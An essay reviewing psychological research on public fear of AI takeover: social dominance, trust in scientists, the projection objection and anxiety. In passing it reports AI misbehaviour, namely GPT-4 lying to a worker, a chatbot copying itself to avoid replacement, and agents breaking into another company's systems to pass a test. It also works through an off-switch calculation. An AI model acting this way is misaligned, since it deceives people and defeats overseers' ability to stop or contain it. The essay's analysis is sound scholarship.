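The best evidence that SDO extends beyond human groups concerns animals. Dhont, Hodson and Leite surveyed 118 students in Belgium, 198 people in the UK (mostly students, with some of their parents) and 573 white Americans. Their questionnaire measured speciesism as support for using animals in ways such as hunting, factory farming and product testing. People higher in SDO supported these practices more in all three countries. The standardised estimates were unusually consistent, at 0.40, 0.37 and 0.40, and about three times as large as the link between RWA and seeing ChatGPT as a danger among Serbian women.

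SDO also helped to explain why people who are prejudiced against ethnic minorities tend to be speciesist. The correlation between the two attitudes was 0.32 in Belgium, 0.19 in the UK and 0.21 in the US. When the researchers controlled for SDO, it fell to 0.13, about zero and 0.04, none statistically significant. RWA had no significant link with speciesism after they controlled for SDO. These results are consistent with a single preference for hierarchy that people apply to both ethnic minorities and animals, but one-off surveys cannot show that this preference came before the two attitudes.

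Dhont and colleagues also asked people in the UK and the US whether the rise of vegetarianism threatens the country's customs. People higher in SDO, who also tended to look down on animals, were more likely to think so (0.33 and 0.47, after controlling for RWA). Apparently, someone can regard a group as inferior and still feel threatened by anyone who wants to raise its status. Similarly, someone might call AI a mere tool and still be alarmed by campaigns for AI rights.

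Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, tested whether the pattern for animals holds for machines. They surveyed 300 Americans online and analysed the answers of 283, whose average social dominance orientation (SDO) was low. They measured SDO with four items and preregistered the prediction that people higher in it would give AI less moral consideration.

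The results did not support this. SDO had no significant link with how much of a mind people expected future AI to have (−0.10), how many kinds of beings they cared about morally (−0.02), or how far they excluded AI from considerations of fairness (0.02). Its correlation with substratism, a prejudice against AI for not being made of living matter, was only 0.16. Being a science fiction fan was a far better predictor, and fans excluded AI from considerations of fairness less (an estimate of −0.36).

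A study of a few hundred people can easily miss a small effect. For exclusion from fairness, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.17 when converted to standard deviations, so a link as strong as the 0.40 for animals is very unlikely. The small number of people high in SDO and the control for political orientation, which overlaps with SDO, may have weakened the link. Even so, the simplest interpretation is that people do not yet place AI in the same hierarchy as animals and ethnic groups. In 2021 many of them may have thought of AI as a kind of appliance, to which a preference for group hierarchy has no obvious relevance.

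Moral concern for AI is a poor guide to fear of it. Pauketat and Anthis also asked whether people saw robots as a threat, for instance to jobs, and perceived threat did not significantly predict any of the same three outcomes. A person can believe both that AI deserves kindness and that it will kill everyone, or believe neither. The data are public, so anybody could check whether SDO correlates with perceived threat in this sample, although a question about jobs is very different from one about extinction.

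Weiß and colleagues studied behaviour in an online experiment in which 95 people, 91% of them women, repeatedly chose how much of €5 to give to a recipient. The recipient was either a person of lower, equal or higher status, or an AI. Participants gave the human recipients between €3.58 and €4.16 on average and the AI €1.32. Offers were about 45 cents lower for each extra point of SDO, and this association did not differ significantly between human and AI recipients.

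The researchers had expected people high in SDO to favour recipients of higher status, but this did not happen. High scorers gave less to everybody, which looks more like selfishness than a wish to keep groups ranked. However, SDO was clearly linked with offers to equals (−0.40) and only weakly with offers to the AI (−0.13), which could mean that SDO matters less when the other party is a machine. The researchers describe the study as pilot-like, and it is too small to settle this.

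Jovančević and colleagues' study of ChatGPT comes closest to the topic of catastrophic risk, because they asked participants about danger to humanity. They had no firm expectation about SDO, reasoning that high scorers might reject a tool that helps lower-status people catch up or embrace one they could use for their own gain. According to the paper's summary, men higher in SDO had more negative attitudes to ChatGPT, while women higher in SDO had more positive ones.

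That summary is not a safe basis for a conclusion, because it misdescribes one of the paper's own estimates for RWA. If the reversal between men and women is real, nobody has a good explanation for it. Jovančević and colleagues also cite Pauketat and Anthis as evidence that SDO partly explains opinions about AI, but Pauketat and Anthis list SDO among the predictors that mattered less than they had expected.

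### SDO and trust in scientists

Most people cannot check the arguments about AI catastrophe themselves, so their views depend partly on whether they trust the experts who warn about it. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. It measured trust with 12 questions about whether scientists are competent, honest, well-meaning and open to other people's views, and measured SDO in every country except Malaysia.

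People higher in SDO trusted scientists less (standardised estimate −0.098, 95% confidence interval −0.104 to −0.092). One standard deviation of trust was 0.70 points on a five-point scale, so an extra standard deviation of SDO goes with about 0.07 points less trust. In a sample this large, there is little doubt that the link exists and is small. Cologna and colleagues suggest that people high in SDO see universities as places that weaken social hierarchies, but did not test this explanation.

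The effect on beliefs about AI would probably be smaller still. Suppose, with an invented number, that each extra standard deviation of trust in scientists makes people 0.3 standard deviations more inclined to accept scientists' warnings about AI. Then:

effect of SDO through trust = −0.098 × 0.3 ≈ −0.03

A survey would need nearly 9,000 people to detect a correlation of that size reliably.

Distrust of scientists could make people more or less worried about AI, because scientists disagree about it. Someone who distrusts them has as much reason to ignore the reassuring ones as the alarmed ones. Many of the best-known warnings also come from current or former employees of AI companies, and a person who dislikes universities may admire successful companies. The unworried white men in the 1994 research trusted institutions more than other people did, and the apparent conflict with the result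 for SDO may arise because they had different institutions in mind. Cologna and colleagues asked about scientists in general. Asking separately about professors, company researchers and chief executives, and telling respondents what each had said about AI, would show whether trust explains any of SDO's effect on views of AI.

### Three predictions about catastrophe

The takeover argument assumes that power is useful for almost any goal. Someone who believes that life is a ruthless contest already accepts something similar about people, and may need little persuading that it applies to machines. They should also find it plausible that AI makes competition fiercer, because that argument assumes that rivals will not hold back out of decency. Ho, Kteily and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Social dominance orientation*, from three decades of research, that SDO drives people to maintain hierarchies.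 If that includes the hierarchy of humans over machines, people high in SDO might also be quick to notice an AI that threatens it.

Someone high in SDO might accept that countries are racing to build AI but conclude that his own country should win, so he would agree with the premise and reject the warning. He may also be less alarmed by a contest between humans and machines if he cares mainly about the contest between nations. Hamer and McFarland report that people high in SDO, like those high in RWA, identify less with humanity as a whole.

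If competitive-world belief shapes views of AI, people who hold it more strongly should be more likely to think that capable AI systems would seek power and that rivals would cut corners on safety. Researchers should measure the belief separately from SDO, because the prediction depends on how people think the world works, not on how they want it to work. If the belief correlated just as strongly with fear of an accident that involved no rivalry, the correlations would probably reflect general pessimism. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

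**AI as a subordinate.** People high in SDO may instead place AI firmly below humans, as they do animals, and find it hard to imagine that order being overturned. They would then consider an AI takeover unlikely. The support for this prediction comes from the animal studies, and the null results of Pauketat and Anthis weaken it. People also may not see AI as subordinate in the first place. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* reports experiments and an analysis of very large collections of text in which AI was more closely associated with dominant groups than with others. People may see AI as powerful, or they may only associate it with the powerful people who own it.

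A negative correlation between SDO and the estimated probability of takeover would support this prediction if belief in lasting human control explained the correlation. Otherwise, the low estimates might come from distrust of scientists or from a wish to protect the industry. An experiment that nobody seems to have run could go further by describing the same AI system to some people as an assistant and to others as a rival. If SDO lowered fear of the assistant and raised fear of the rival, both predictions would be partly right.

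**Concentrated power.** The third prediction is that people low in SDO, who object to one group dominating another, will worry most about AI that lets a company, a class or a government rule everyone else. Unlike the alarm of people high in RWA, their objection should not depend much on who the rulers are. It also doesn't require believing that machines have goals of their own. They could consider the takeover argument far-fetched and still be very worried by the misuse argument.

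Asking about probability and severity separately is especially important here, because two people might agree that AI will probably concentrate wealth and force in a few hands, while only the one low in SDO calls this a catastrophe. The prediction holds only if low scorers rate such an outcome as worse than high scorers do, and if the difference remains after controlling for political party, since people on the left may distrust technology companies for other reasons. No suitable survey of researchers or the public seems to exist.

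The predictions imply different patterns of correlation with SDO:

| Judgement about AI | World as a contest | AI as a subordinate | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by AI is likely | Positive | Negative | Near zero |
| Rivals will race and cut corners | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |
| Rule by a few through AI would be a catastrophe | No clear prediction | Near zero | Negative |

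More than one of these patterns could hold in the same population, and a question about "the risk from AI" in general could not distinguish them. The two parts of SDO might also predict different judgements, with support for dominance mattering more for views on takeover and opposition to equality mattering more for views on rule by a few. A survey that tests this should measure SDO well before it mentions AI, because in some experiments the threat of robots raised people's preference for hierarchy.

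## Whether fear of an AI takeover projects a human wish to dominate

People who see life as a ruthless contest may find it natural that machines would seek power, and a sceptic can turn this into an objection to the takeover argument. Humans compete for dominance, the sceptic argues, so they imagine that a very intelligent machine would do the same, mistaking a habit of their own species for a property of intelligence. This objection combines claims about machines with a claim about the people who fear them, and there is much less evidence for the claim about people.

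### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

The best-known version of this objection comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2015 that stories of AI disaster project an "alpha-male psychology" onto the concept of intelligence. He argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that despots exist because of how natural selection shaped humans. He found it telling that technology forecasters rarely imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to rule.

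In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. They argue that animals' goals come from natural selection, which built in instincts to survive and reproduce, rather than from intelligence itself. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance and so have offspring, which is why intelligence and dominance now seem inseparable to us. AI systems never went through natural selection, so in their view these systems have no survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

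Zador and LeCun suggest that a species descended from elephants or orangutans might see no link between intelligence and dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They have other worries about AI and expect people to use it as a weapon, but they think that even in the worst case robots "will remain under our command".

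LeCun later made the same case on social media. According to The Decoder's *Humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he said that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, and that the urge to dominate varies from person to person. If the urge does vary and people project it onto machines, those who feel it more strongly should be more likely to see it in machines, which makes part of the objection testable.

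LeCun remains unworried, but he now relies mostly on other arguments. On 1 October 2026, he blamed the summer's incidents with AI agents on poor design and oversight (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). In Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction because current AI is not clever enough to control humanity and will improve only gradually (박, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026). Most recently, on 22 November, he responded to Elon Musk's declaration that superintelligence had arrived by asking why fully autonomous cars don't exist yet (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

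None of these arguments is about dominance, although a French summary from October, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, still attributes to LeCun the view that domination comes from human evolution. The change of emphasis matters because an argument from limited ability holds only while machines remain limited, whereas the dominance argument, if sound, would hold however capable they became.

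The objection depends on three premises:

- An AI takeover requires machines with a drive to dominate.
- AI systems will lack this drive unless someone gives it to them.
- People accept the takeover argument because they have the drive themselves or expect it in others.

The premises about machines, if true, would show that the takeover argument is wrong, while the premise about people would explain why some believe it anyway. A sceptic can be right about machines but mistaken about why people fear a takeover. The reverse is also possible, since someone might fear AI because they want to dominate others and still be correct about the danger.

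### Seeking power without wanting it

The standard reply is that power is useful for almost any goal, so a machine could seek power without wanting it for its own sake. A charity that vaccinates children needs money, staff and permission to operate, and it will resist being closed down even if nobody who works there enjoys ruling over anyone. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

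A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent cares only about finishing a task. It has a 90% chance of finishing if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that its operator will switch it off first. The agent could disable the off switch, which would take time and lower its chance of finishing by two percentage points. Its chances are then:

leave the switch alone: 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

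disable the switch: 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88

An agent that picks the higher number disables the switch. Nothing in the calculation represents a wish to survive or to rule.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks this picture of intelligence is mistaken. She told Quanta that if you ask someone to fetch you a cup of coffee, they don't start accumulating all the world's resources and making sure that nobody can stop them. The same calculation explains part of her example. On a short errand, the chance of being stopped might be 0.1%. Leaving the switch alone then gives about 0.899, which is more than 0.88, so the agent does the errand. People who fear takeover mostly have longer, more open-ended tasks in mind, where an interruption is likelier and extra resources help more.

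The rest of the explanation is that a person who fetches coffee also cares about other things, such as not being arrested. If the agent also counted disobeying its operator as a loss of 0.10, disabling the switch would be worth only 0.78, so it would leave the switch alone. The reply to Pinker, Zador and LeCun therefore shows that lacking a drive to dominate is not enough to keep capable machines from seizing power, but it doesn't prove that they will. That depends on what else they care about, how good their options are, and whether they choose actions in anything like this way, which Mitchell doubts.

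Zador and LeCun's elephant example supports the reply more than the objection. They say that males fight because winning lets them mate, which makes dominance a means to an end. Natural selection made seeking dominance an instinct in male elephants, but a machine that can plan might come to seek it by reasoning.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist whom Quanta Magazine also interviewed, makes the deeper objection that a system can care about its survival only if it has something like a body, with parts that depend on one another and may fail. What a chatbot writes has no effect on whether it continues to exist, so nothing is at stake for it. Quanta's essay concludes that self-preservation has to be a system's core goal and can't be a subgoal. Di Paolo may be right about caring, but an agent could keep its off switch from being pressed without caring about its survival, just as a chess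 program protects its queen without caring about the queen.

Some people who warn about AI takeover say things that sound like projection. Quanta reports that Hinton, describing an experiment in which a chatbot copied itself to another server, told an audience that such systems "want to survive like we do". The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum that four billion years of evolution show that anything that wants to survive learns to lie. Zador and LeCun's objection that machines did not go through evolution applies to Harari's argument, but not to Hinton's separate argument about subgoals.

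### What training might instil

Although AI systems did not inherit instincts from primates, developers train most of them on enormous amounts of human writing. People in that writing lie, plead for their lives and plot against their bosses. A model that learns to continue such text learns how people do these things, whether or not it has anything like the feelings behind them.

Harari's favourite story about AI manipulation illustrates this, though not in the way he intends. The AI model GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a picture puzzle of the kind websites use to keep out machines. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. Quanta's essay shows that researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and nudged it when it lost track, but the model made up the impairment itself. The essay attributes this to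 the many online accounts of how hard these puzzles are for people with poor sight, which made it a likely reason for the model to give. That explains the lie without assuming that the model wished to deceive, but the worker still believed it.

The experiment that Hinton described supports the sceptics more clearly. The researchers instructed the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and told it that nothing else mattered. They also gave it a company email announcing its replacement, along with hints about how it might copy itself. Quanta concludes that today's systems show no evidence of having developed goals or a will to survive. That fits the premise that machines lack such drives unless someone supplies them. But an instruction that anyone could type in a minute was enough to produce the behaviour. Mitchell herself says that systems with access to the real world could have catastrophic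 effects "even if they're just role-playing".

Retraining can also bring out something like a human personality. In at least one experiment, a small amount of training on answers typical of manipulative and callous people led language models to give similar answers to questions outside the training material. The experimenters chose these traits deliberately, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. It does suggest that the models had already learned the pattern and that a little training is enough to activate it.

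Training on tasks might also instil power-seeking. Developers reward a system for completing tasks, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward. If getting around a restriction often helps and nobody notices, training will tend to strengthen that habit too. As in natural selection, behaviour that succeeds becomes more common, but developers can look for unwanted behaviour and penalise it. LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. That is true of many answers, but developers have to find the behaviour first.

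The most discussed real case is the incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' apparent motive was to get credit on the test OpenAI had set them. This favours Zador and LeCun on the narrow question of drives, since the agents apparently wanted to pass a test rather than to rule. It also fits the reply to them, because the agents gained access that nobody had meant them to have while pursuing a goal unrelated to power.

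LeCun told Forlini that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI had put them in badly designed enclosures. His claim is correct if it means that OpenAI asked them to solve the problems, but OpenAI did not ask them to attack another company. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes this and similar cases as models responding to innocuous instructions in ways humans never intended. It also reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

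LeCun and Cotra disagree less about the agents' goals than about what those goals imply. LeCun concludes that better enclosures are needed, while Cotra, who expects capabilities to grow very quickly, thinks more capable agents with equally innocent goals could do far more damage. METR does not claim to know where such motives come from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish how these motives arise from training and from the conditions in which companies use the agents. Until someone does, confident claims about which motives training will or won't instil go beyond the evidence.

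### Whether the people who fear takeover are projecting

The premise about people is an empirical claim, and neither Pinker nor Zador and LeCun offered data for it. It is also ambiguous, because "projection" has two meanings. It can mean assuming that others are like oneself, as when a person who cheats at cards suspects everyone else of cheating. In that sense, people who want to dominate should find the takeover argument more plausible than others do. In the older, Freudian sense, people attribute to others a wish that they deny having. A questionnaire might then miss the wish, because people who have it would answer that they don't. A sceptic who means projection in this sense has to say what evidence could count against the claim, since otherwise both high and low scores would support it.

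People could also expect a drive to dominate in others without having it themselves, as a shy office worker might well do after years under ambitious managers. The closest measure of this expectation is competitive-world belief, but no one has tested whether it is linked to belief in an AI takeover.

The closest study, published in the Swiss Journal of Psychology, tested 325 people for the Dark Triad, three traits that often occur together: Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate others), psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsiveness) and narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance). The researchers measured concern about two kinds of AI separately. For narrow AI, which does specific jobs, they used risks that had worried the public in earlier research. For artificial general intelligence, they described scenarios of AI deception from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's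 2014 book *Superintelligence* and asked how plausible and probable each one was.

In Bostrom's best-known scenario, a weak AI behaves well to gain humans' trust, then stops once it is strong enough to resist them. The scenarios present deception as coming with intelligence. This is very close to the link that Zador and LeCun reject, so the study is a reasonable place to look for projection.

Machiavellianism and psychopathy each predicted perceived risk from narrow AI, even after the researchers controlled for the overlap among the Dark Triad traits and for the Big Five personality traits. Among people who said they knew something about machine learning, the Dark Triad traits were associated with perceived risk from general AI. The abstract gives neither the direction nor the size of these associations. Projection would require people high in the traits to find takeover scenarios more plausible,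 so without the direction, the associations aren't evidence for or against it.

The result for people with knowledge of machine learning should not be applied to AI researchers, because participants rated their own knowledge, and someone who has taken one online course may say they qualify. Another study found no link between the Dark Triad and attitudes to AI in general.

Even if people with dark traits were more afraid of an AI takeover, projection would not be the only possible explanation. *People with “dark” personality traits see the world as fundamentally meaningless* (Hedrih, 2026) describes four studies of German-speaking adults in which people with more of what dark traits have in common saw the world as less pleasurable, less stable and less meaningful. Someone who sees the world this way might give a high probability to any disaster, including an asteroid strike, which has no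 intentions behind it and so cannot be explained by projection. Manipulative people may also understand deception better, in which case they might rate Bostrom's scenarios as plausible because their experience helps them see how the deception would work.

The Dark Triad and social dominance orientation (SDO) are also distinct, although people high in one tend to be somewhat higher in the other. The Dark Triad describes how someone treats other individuals and regards himself, whereas SDO concerns groups, so a con man who cheats rich and poor alike may score low on SDO. Neither is exactly what Pinker had in mind, which is a personal wish to be in charge, so a proper test would need to measure that wish.

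The limited evidence on differences between men and women does not support Pinker's version. If an alpha-male psychology caused the fear, men should fear AI more than women do, but the studies that Jovančević and colleagues review suggest the opposite. This evidence is weak, because a man can enjoy using a chatbot and still expect a takeover, and because Pinker was writing about a small group of technologists, not men in general.

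LeCun's newer diagnoses make it less clear which trait is supposed to explain the warnings about AI. He told Forlini that adherents of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI, suffer from "paranoia" in AI laboratories. In a lecture in Paris in September 2026, reported in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he attributed the warnings partly to a wish to appear ethical and to "un énorme complexe de supériorité", an enormous superiority complex. A wish to dominate, paranoia and a superiority complex each predict something different. Paranoid people, for example, should expect harm from many sources, not only AI. An explanation that can switch between these traits as needed therefore predicts very little.

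Forlini also mentions a Financial Times report that staff at several AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared that their work could cause serious harm. Someone who sincerely believes that her work may kill people has a reason to be distressed, so the belief may have caused the distress, and the report is not clear evidence for LeCun's diagnosis. Only measurements from before these people formed their views on AI could show whether the distress came first.

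### Fear of machines as fear of companies

Other critics think that people do project something onto AI, but trace it to the economy rather than to human nature. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". In an article that Mitchell described to Quanta Magazine, Chiang asks what pursues a single goal whatever the consequences, even if it uses up the world's resources, and answers that a big corporation does.

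Blix and Glimmer (2025) develop this into a theory in *Why We Fear AI*. They begin by observing that a company has to seek profit whatever its managers would prefer. A chief executive who makes too little profit loses the job to someone who will make more, and a company that stops growing loses its market to a rival. The drive for profit therefore seems to belong to nobody. People find that hard to imagine, so they look for someone behind it. Chatbots likewise produce text that no author means, and people can't help inferring an author.

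Blix and Glimmer suspect that people attribute the motives of companies to AI. The only technology people know that seems to have a will of its own is technology that a company runs for profit, so when a machine starts to talk, they imagine that it wants what companies want. The standard example of an AI takeover fits this explanation. Someone tells a superintelligent AI to make paper clips, and it turns the whole Earth, including humans, into paper clips. Blix and Glimmer read this as a story about production without limit, in which the AI gets the blame that belongs to the pursuit of profit.

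This account has an advantage over Pinker's because it explains why people so often imagine AI systems that want to expand and so rarely imagine ones that want to humiliate anyone. It also explains why people with no particular wish to dominate might find the story convincing. Blix and Glimmer think marketing partly explains the warnings, but that it can't account for why the stories appeal to people who have nothing to sell.

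As an objection to the takeover argument, however, Blix and Glimmer's account of companies undermines itself. A company has no testosterone and no evolutionary history of its own, yet they describe it as seeking resources and resisting being stopped, because companies that behave otherwise disappear. This is an example of power-seeking without an instinct for it, which Zador and LeCun find implausible in machines. The example is imperfect, since companies consist of people who do have instincts. And if laws and rivals keep companies in check, similar restraints might work on AI.

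Blix and Glimmer predict that fear will mean different things to different classes. An executive may experience the drive for profit as his own, while an AI researcher who could lose her job for discussing risks experiences it as a threat. As stated, the theory is hard to test, because it allows a billionaire and a dock worker to have the same fear for opposite reasons. But if fear of takeover is really fear of companies, as one version of the theory holds, people should be much less afraid of an AI system from a public university than of an equally capable one from a corporation. Researchers could test this by describing the same system to everyone and varying only who built it. The takeover argument gives little reason to expect a difference, provided both developers are equally careful.

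### Projecting harmlessness

People who accept the takeover argument can also accuse sceptics of projection. Sceptics may be decent people who have mostly met decent people, and so assume that clever machines will be as harmless as their clever colleagues. No study seems to have tested this, but the sceptics' own examples make it somewhat plausible.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun compares future AI systems to PhD students and to "a staff of diligent research assistants". Even if they are better at research than the scientists who direct them, he says, "we will still be their boss". In his social media post about dominance, he compared AI to politicians' staff, who are often cleverer than their leader and have no desire for the leader's job. Mitchell's coffee example also describes how an ordinary person behaves. Each comparison makes the machine easier to imagine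 by giving it the habits of a cooperative person.

Most human assistants don't plot against their employers, partly because they like other people and feel guilt, and partly because they could go to prison and would probably fail. The feelings evolved, while the other restraints come from law and limited power. A sceptic who argues that AI systems have no drive to dominate because they never evolved must also accept that they have no evolved guilt or affection. LeCun would probably answer that engineers will design AI to be obedient, but that is a separate argument, which depends on whether they know how.

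LeCun notes that his comparison is limited because PhD students are trained to eventually become autonomous, which he doesn't intend for AI. How far the comparison holds therefore depends on what developers build, and many are already trying to make agents that work for longer without supervision.

One survey could test both accusations, because they imply opposite predictions about the same people. Researchers could measure how much participants want to be in charge and how trusting they are, then ask them what a highly capable colleague would do with the chance to take over an organisation, and what a highly capable AI system would do with the same chance. They would also ask about a disaster that involves no intentions, such as an asteroid strike. If people project, those who want power should expect more takeover attempts from both the colleague and the AI, trusting people should expect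 fewer, and neither trait should affect estimates for the asteroid. If the traits predict what people expect of the colleague but not of the AI, both accusations are wrong.

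## Anxiety, conspiracy mentality and apocalyptic belief

LeCun's remark about paranoia draws on a popular picture of those who warn about AI as anxious, suspicious people who have always half expected the end of the world and have found a modern reason to expect it in AI. People less often describe the opposite character, who loves gadgets, takes risks easily, trusts that things will work out, and may be calmer about AI than the evidence warrants. Psychologists have studied whether many of these traits correlate with the public's views of AI, but most asked whether people like AI, and hardly any asked how likely people think a catastrophe is.

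### Traits that might raise or lower alarm

Neuroticism, one of the Big Five personality traits, is a tendency to feel tense, anxious and easily upset. It should affect how much people worry about AI more than which argument they accept, because being anxious doesn't give people a particular reason to prefer the takeover argument to the misuse argument.

Conspiracy mentality is a general readiness to suspect that hidden groups are behind important events. One questionnaire measures it with five statements, including "many important things happen in the world, which the public is never informed about". People can agree with that statement without believing a conspiracy theory, because governments do keep secrets. A person's average over all five statements is therefore more informative.

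Apocalyptic belief is a set of convictions about how and when the world will end. It is closer to a worldview than to a personality trait, and people can hold very different versions of it, such as that God will end the world or that a nuclear war will.

Two other dispositions, risk propensity and technological optimism, should make people calmer about AI risk. Risk propensity is a willingness to do things whose outcome is uncertain. Technological optimism is the expectation that new technology will do more good than harm and that people will fix the problems it causes. Researchers have mostly measured traits related to technological optimism, such as how readily a person adopts new devices, but someone can adopt new devices readily and still think technology is harming society.

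### Disliking AI and expecting a catastrophe

A person's attitude to AI can differ sharply from their catastrophic forecast, which is how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. An illustrator who has lost most of her work to image generators might detest AI but think a machine takeover is nonsense. A programmer might use AI all day, look forward to the next version, and still put the chance of human extinction at 20%. On a questionnaire about attitudes, she would score as more pessimistic than he would, although he thinks a catastrophe is more likely.

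Whether someone agrees with "I worry that AI will take over the world" depends on how likely they think a takeover is, how bad they think it would be, and how much they worry in general. This is a particular problem for research on neuroticism, because if two people both put the chance of takeover at 5%, the more anxious one would still be more likely to agree with the statement.

General dislike of AI and fear of advanced AI are only loosely related. In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) asked 159 Americans to rate AI on four scales, such as bad to good and dangerous to safe. They also used statements about AI becoming uncontrollable to measure fear of the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts to improve itself. The correlation between liking AI and fearing the singularity was −0.30, so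 each measure accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. Fearing an outcome is different from forecasting it, so attitudes could be even more weakly related to forecasts.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to separating the two. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things that AI might do within ten years. Each person judged a random 15, so about 230 people judged each one. For each item, each person separately rated whether it would happen, how risky it was, how useful it was, and whether it was positive or negative. The team converted the average ratings to a scale from −100% to +100%, on which 0 is neutral, so these percentages are not probabilities.

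| In ten years, AI… | Will it happen? | Is it positive? | Is it risky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +67.7% | −66.1% | +68.4% |
| supervises our private life | +55.6% | −50.6% | +67.1% |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18.1% | −45.8% | +57.2% |
| destroys humanity | −19.8% | −43.4% | +42.3% |

People disliked the prospect of AI escaping human control about as much as the prospect of it destroying humanity, but on balance they expected only the first. Across all 71 statements, how positively people rated an outcome was almost uncorrelated with how much they expected it (a correlation of 0.05).

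Taken literally, the table also shows that Germans consider surveillance worse than extinction, which is hard to believe. Although the survey asked about likelihood and badness separately, respondents may have rated extinction as less bad because they thought it unlikely. They may also have answered quickly, and Brauner and colleagues describe the ratings as quick, heuristic judgements.

Political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction affect other concerns. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, described present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or described AI's benefits. The catastrophe headlines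 increased fear of such scenarios, but people remained much more concerned about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike AI, adds that the catastrophe headlines did not reduce concern about current harms.

People can evidently become more afraid of extinction from AI without caring less about present harms such as biased software, so a single score for negativity toward AI can't show which concern a person has. If suspicious people score as more negative, they may fear an AI takeover, or they may just resent automated job interviews.

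The experiments are also a useful check on psychological explanations in general, because Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random. The groups should have had the same mix of personalities, so any difference in fear came from what they read. Like the other studies of worry, however, the experiments measured concern rather than probability estimates.

### The anxious pessimist

Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, tested the popular picture most thoroughly, though only for attitudes. They had 298 Americans from an online work platform, about two thirds of them men, rate 12 statements about AI. The statements, printed in *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians*, include "I am afraid of AI" and "AI will make this world a better place". None mentions extinction, takeover or loss of control.

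The team expected neurotic people to dislike AI. In earlier research, neurotic people had found a humanlike robot eerier than other people did and had more doubts about self-driving cars. But the correlation between neuroticism and a favourable attitude to AI was only −0.07, which chance could easily produce. With 298 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.04, so a weak link could still exist, but a strong one is unlikely. When the researchers controlled for the other traits, the estimate became positive (0.10) but was still not significant.

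None of the three Dark Triad traits predicted attitudes to AI in the regression, which controlled for age, gender and the five broad personality traits. Before these controls, psychopathy had a weak negative correlation with liking AI (−0.12). The team had instead predicted that psychopathic people would like AI more because they feel less fear.

For *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023, half of whom first used a chatbot for at least ten minutes. People who were more neurotic or lonelier had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. People with higher self-esteem, and those who described themselves as sociable and socially competent, had more favourable views. The abstract reports the directions of these links but not their sizes.

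Guingrich and Graziano measured worry and general attitudes toward AI, not "P(doom)", which usually means the probability that a person assigns to an AI catastrophe. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that they asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and most disagreed. Their personality test had only ten items for five traits, so each person's neuroticism score was imprecise.

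The two studies may not contradict each other. Many of the statements Stein and colleagues used are about wanting to use AI, and an anxious person can find a chatbot useful while dreading what the technology will do to society. Anxious people may also have agreed with the worry statements because they were about worrying. A better test would have people estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe and of other disasters, to show whether neurotic people are pessimistic about AI in particular.

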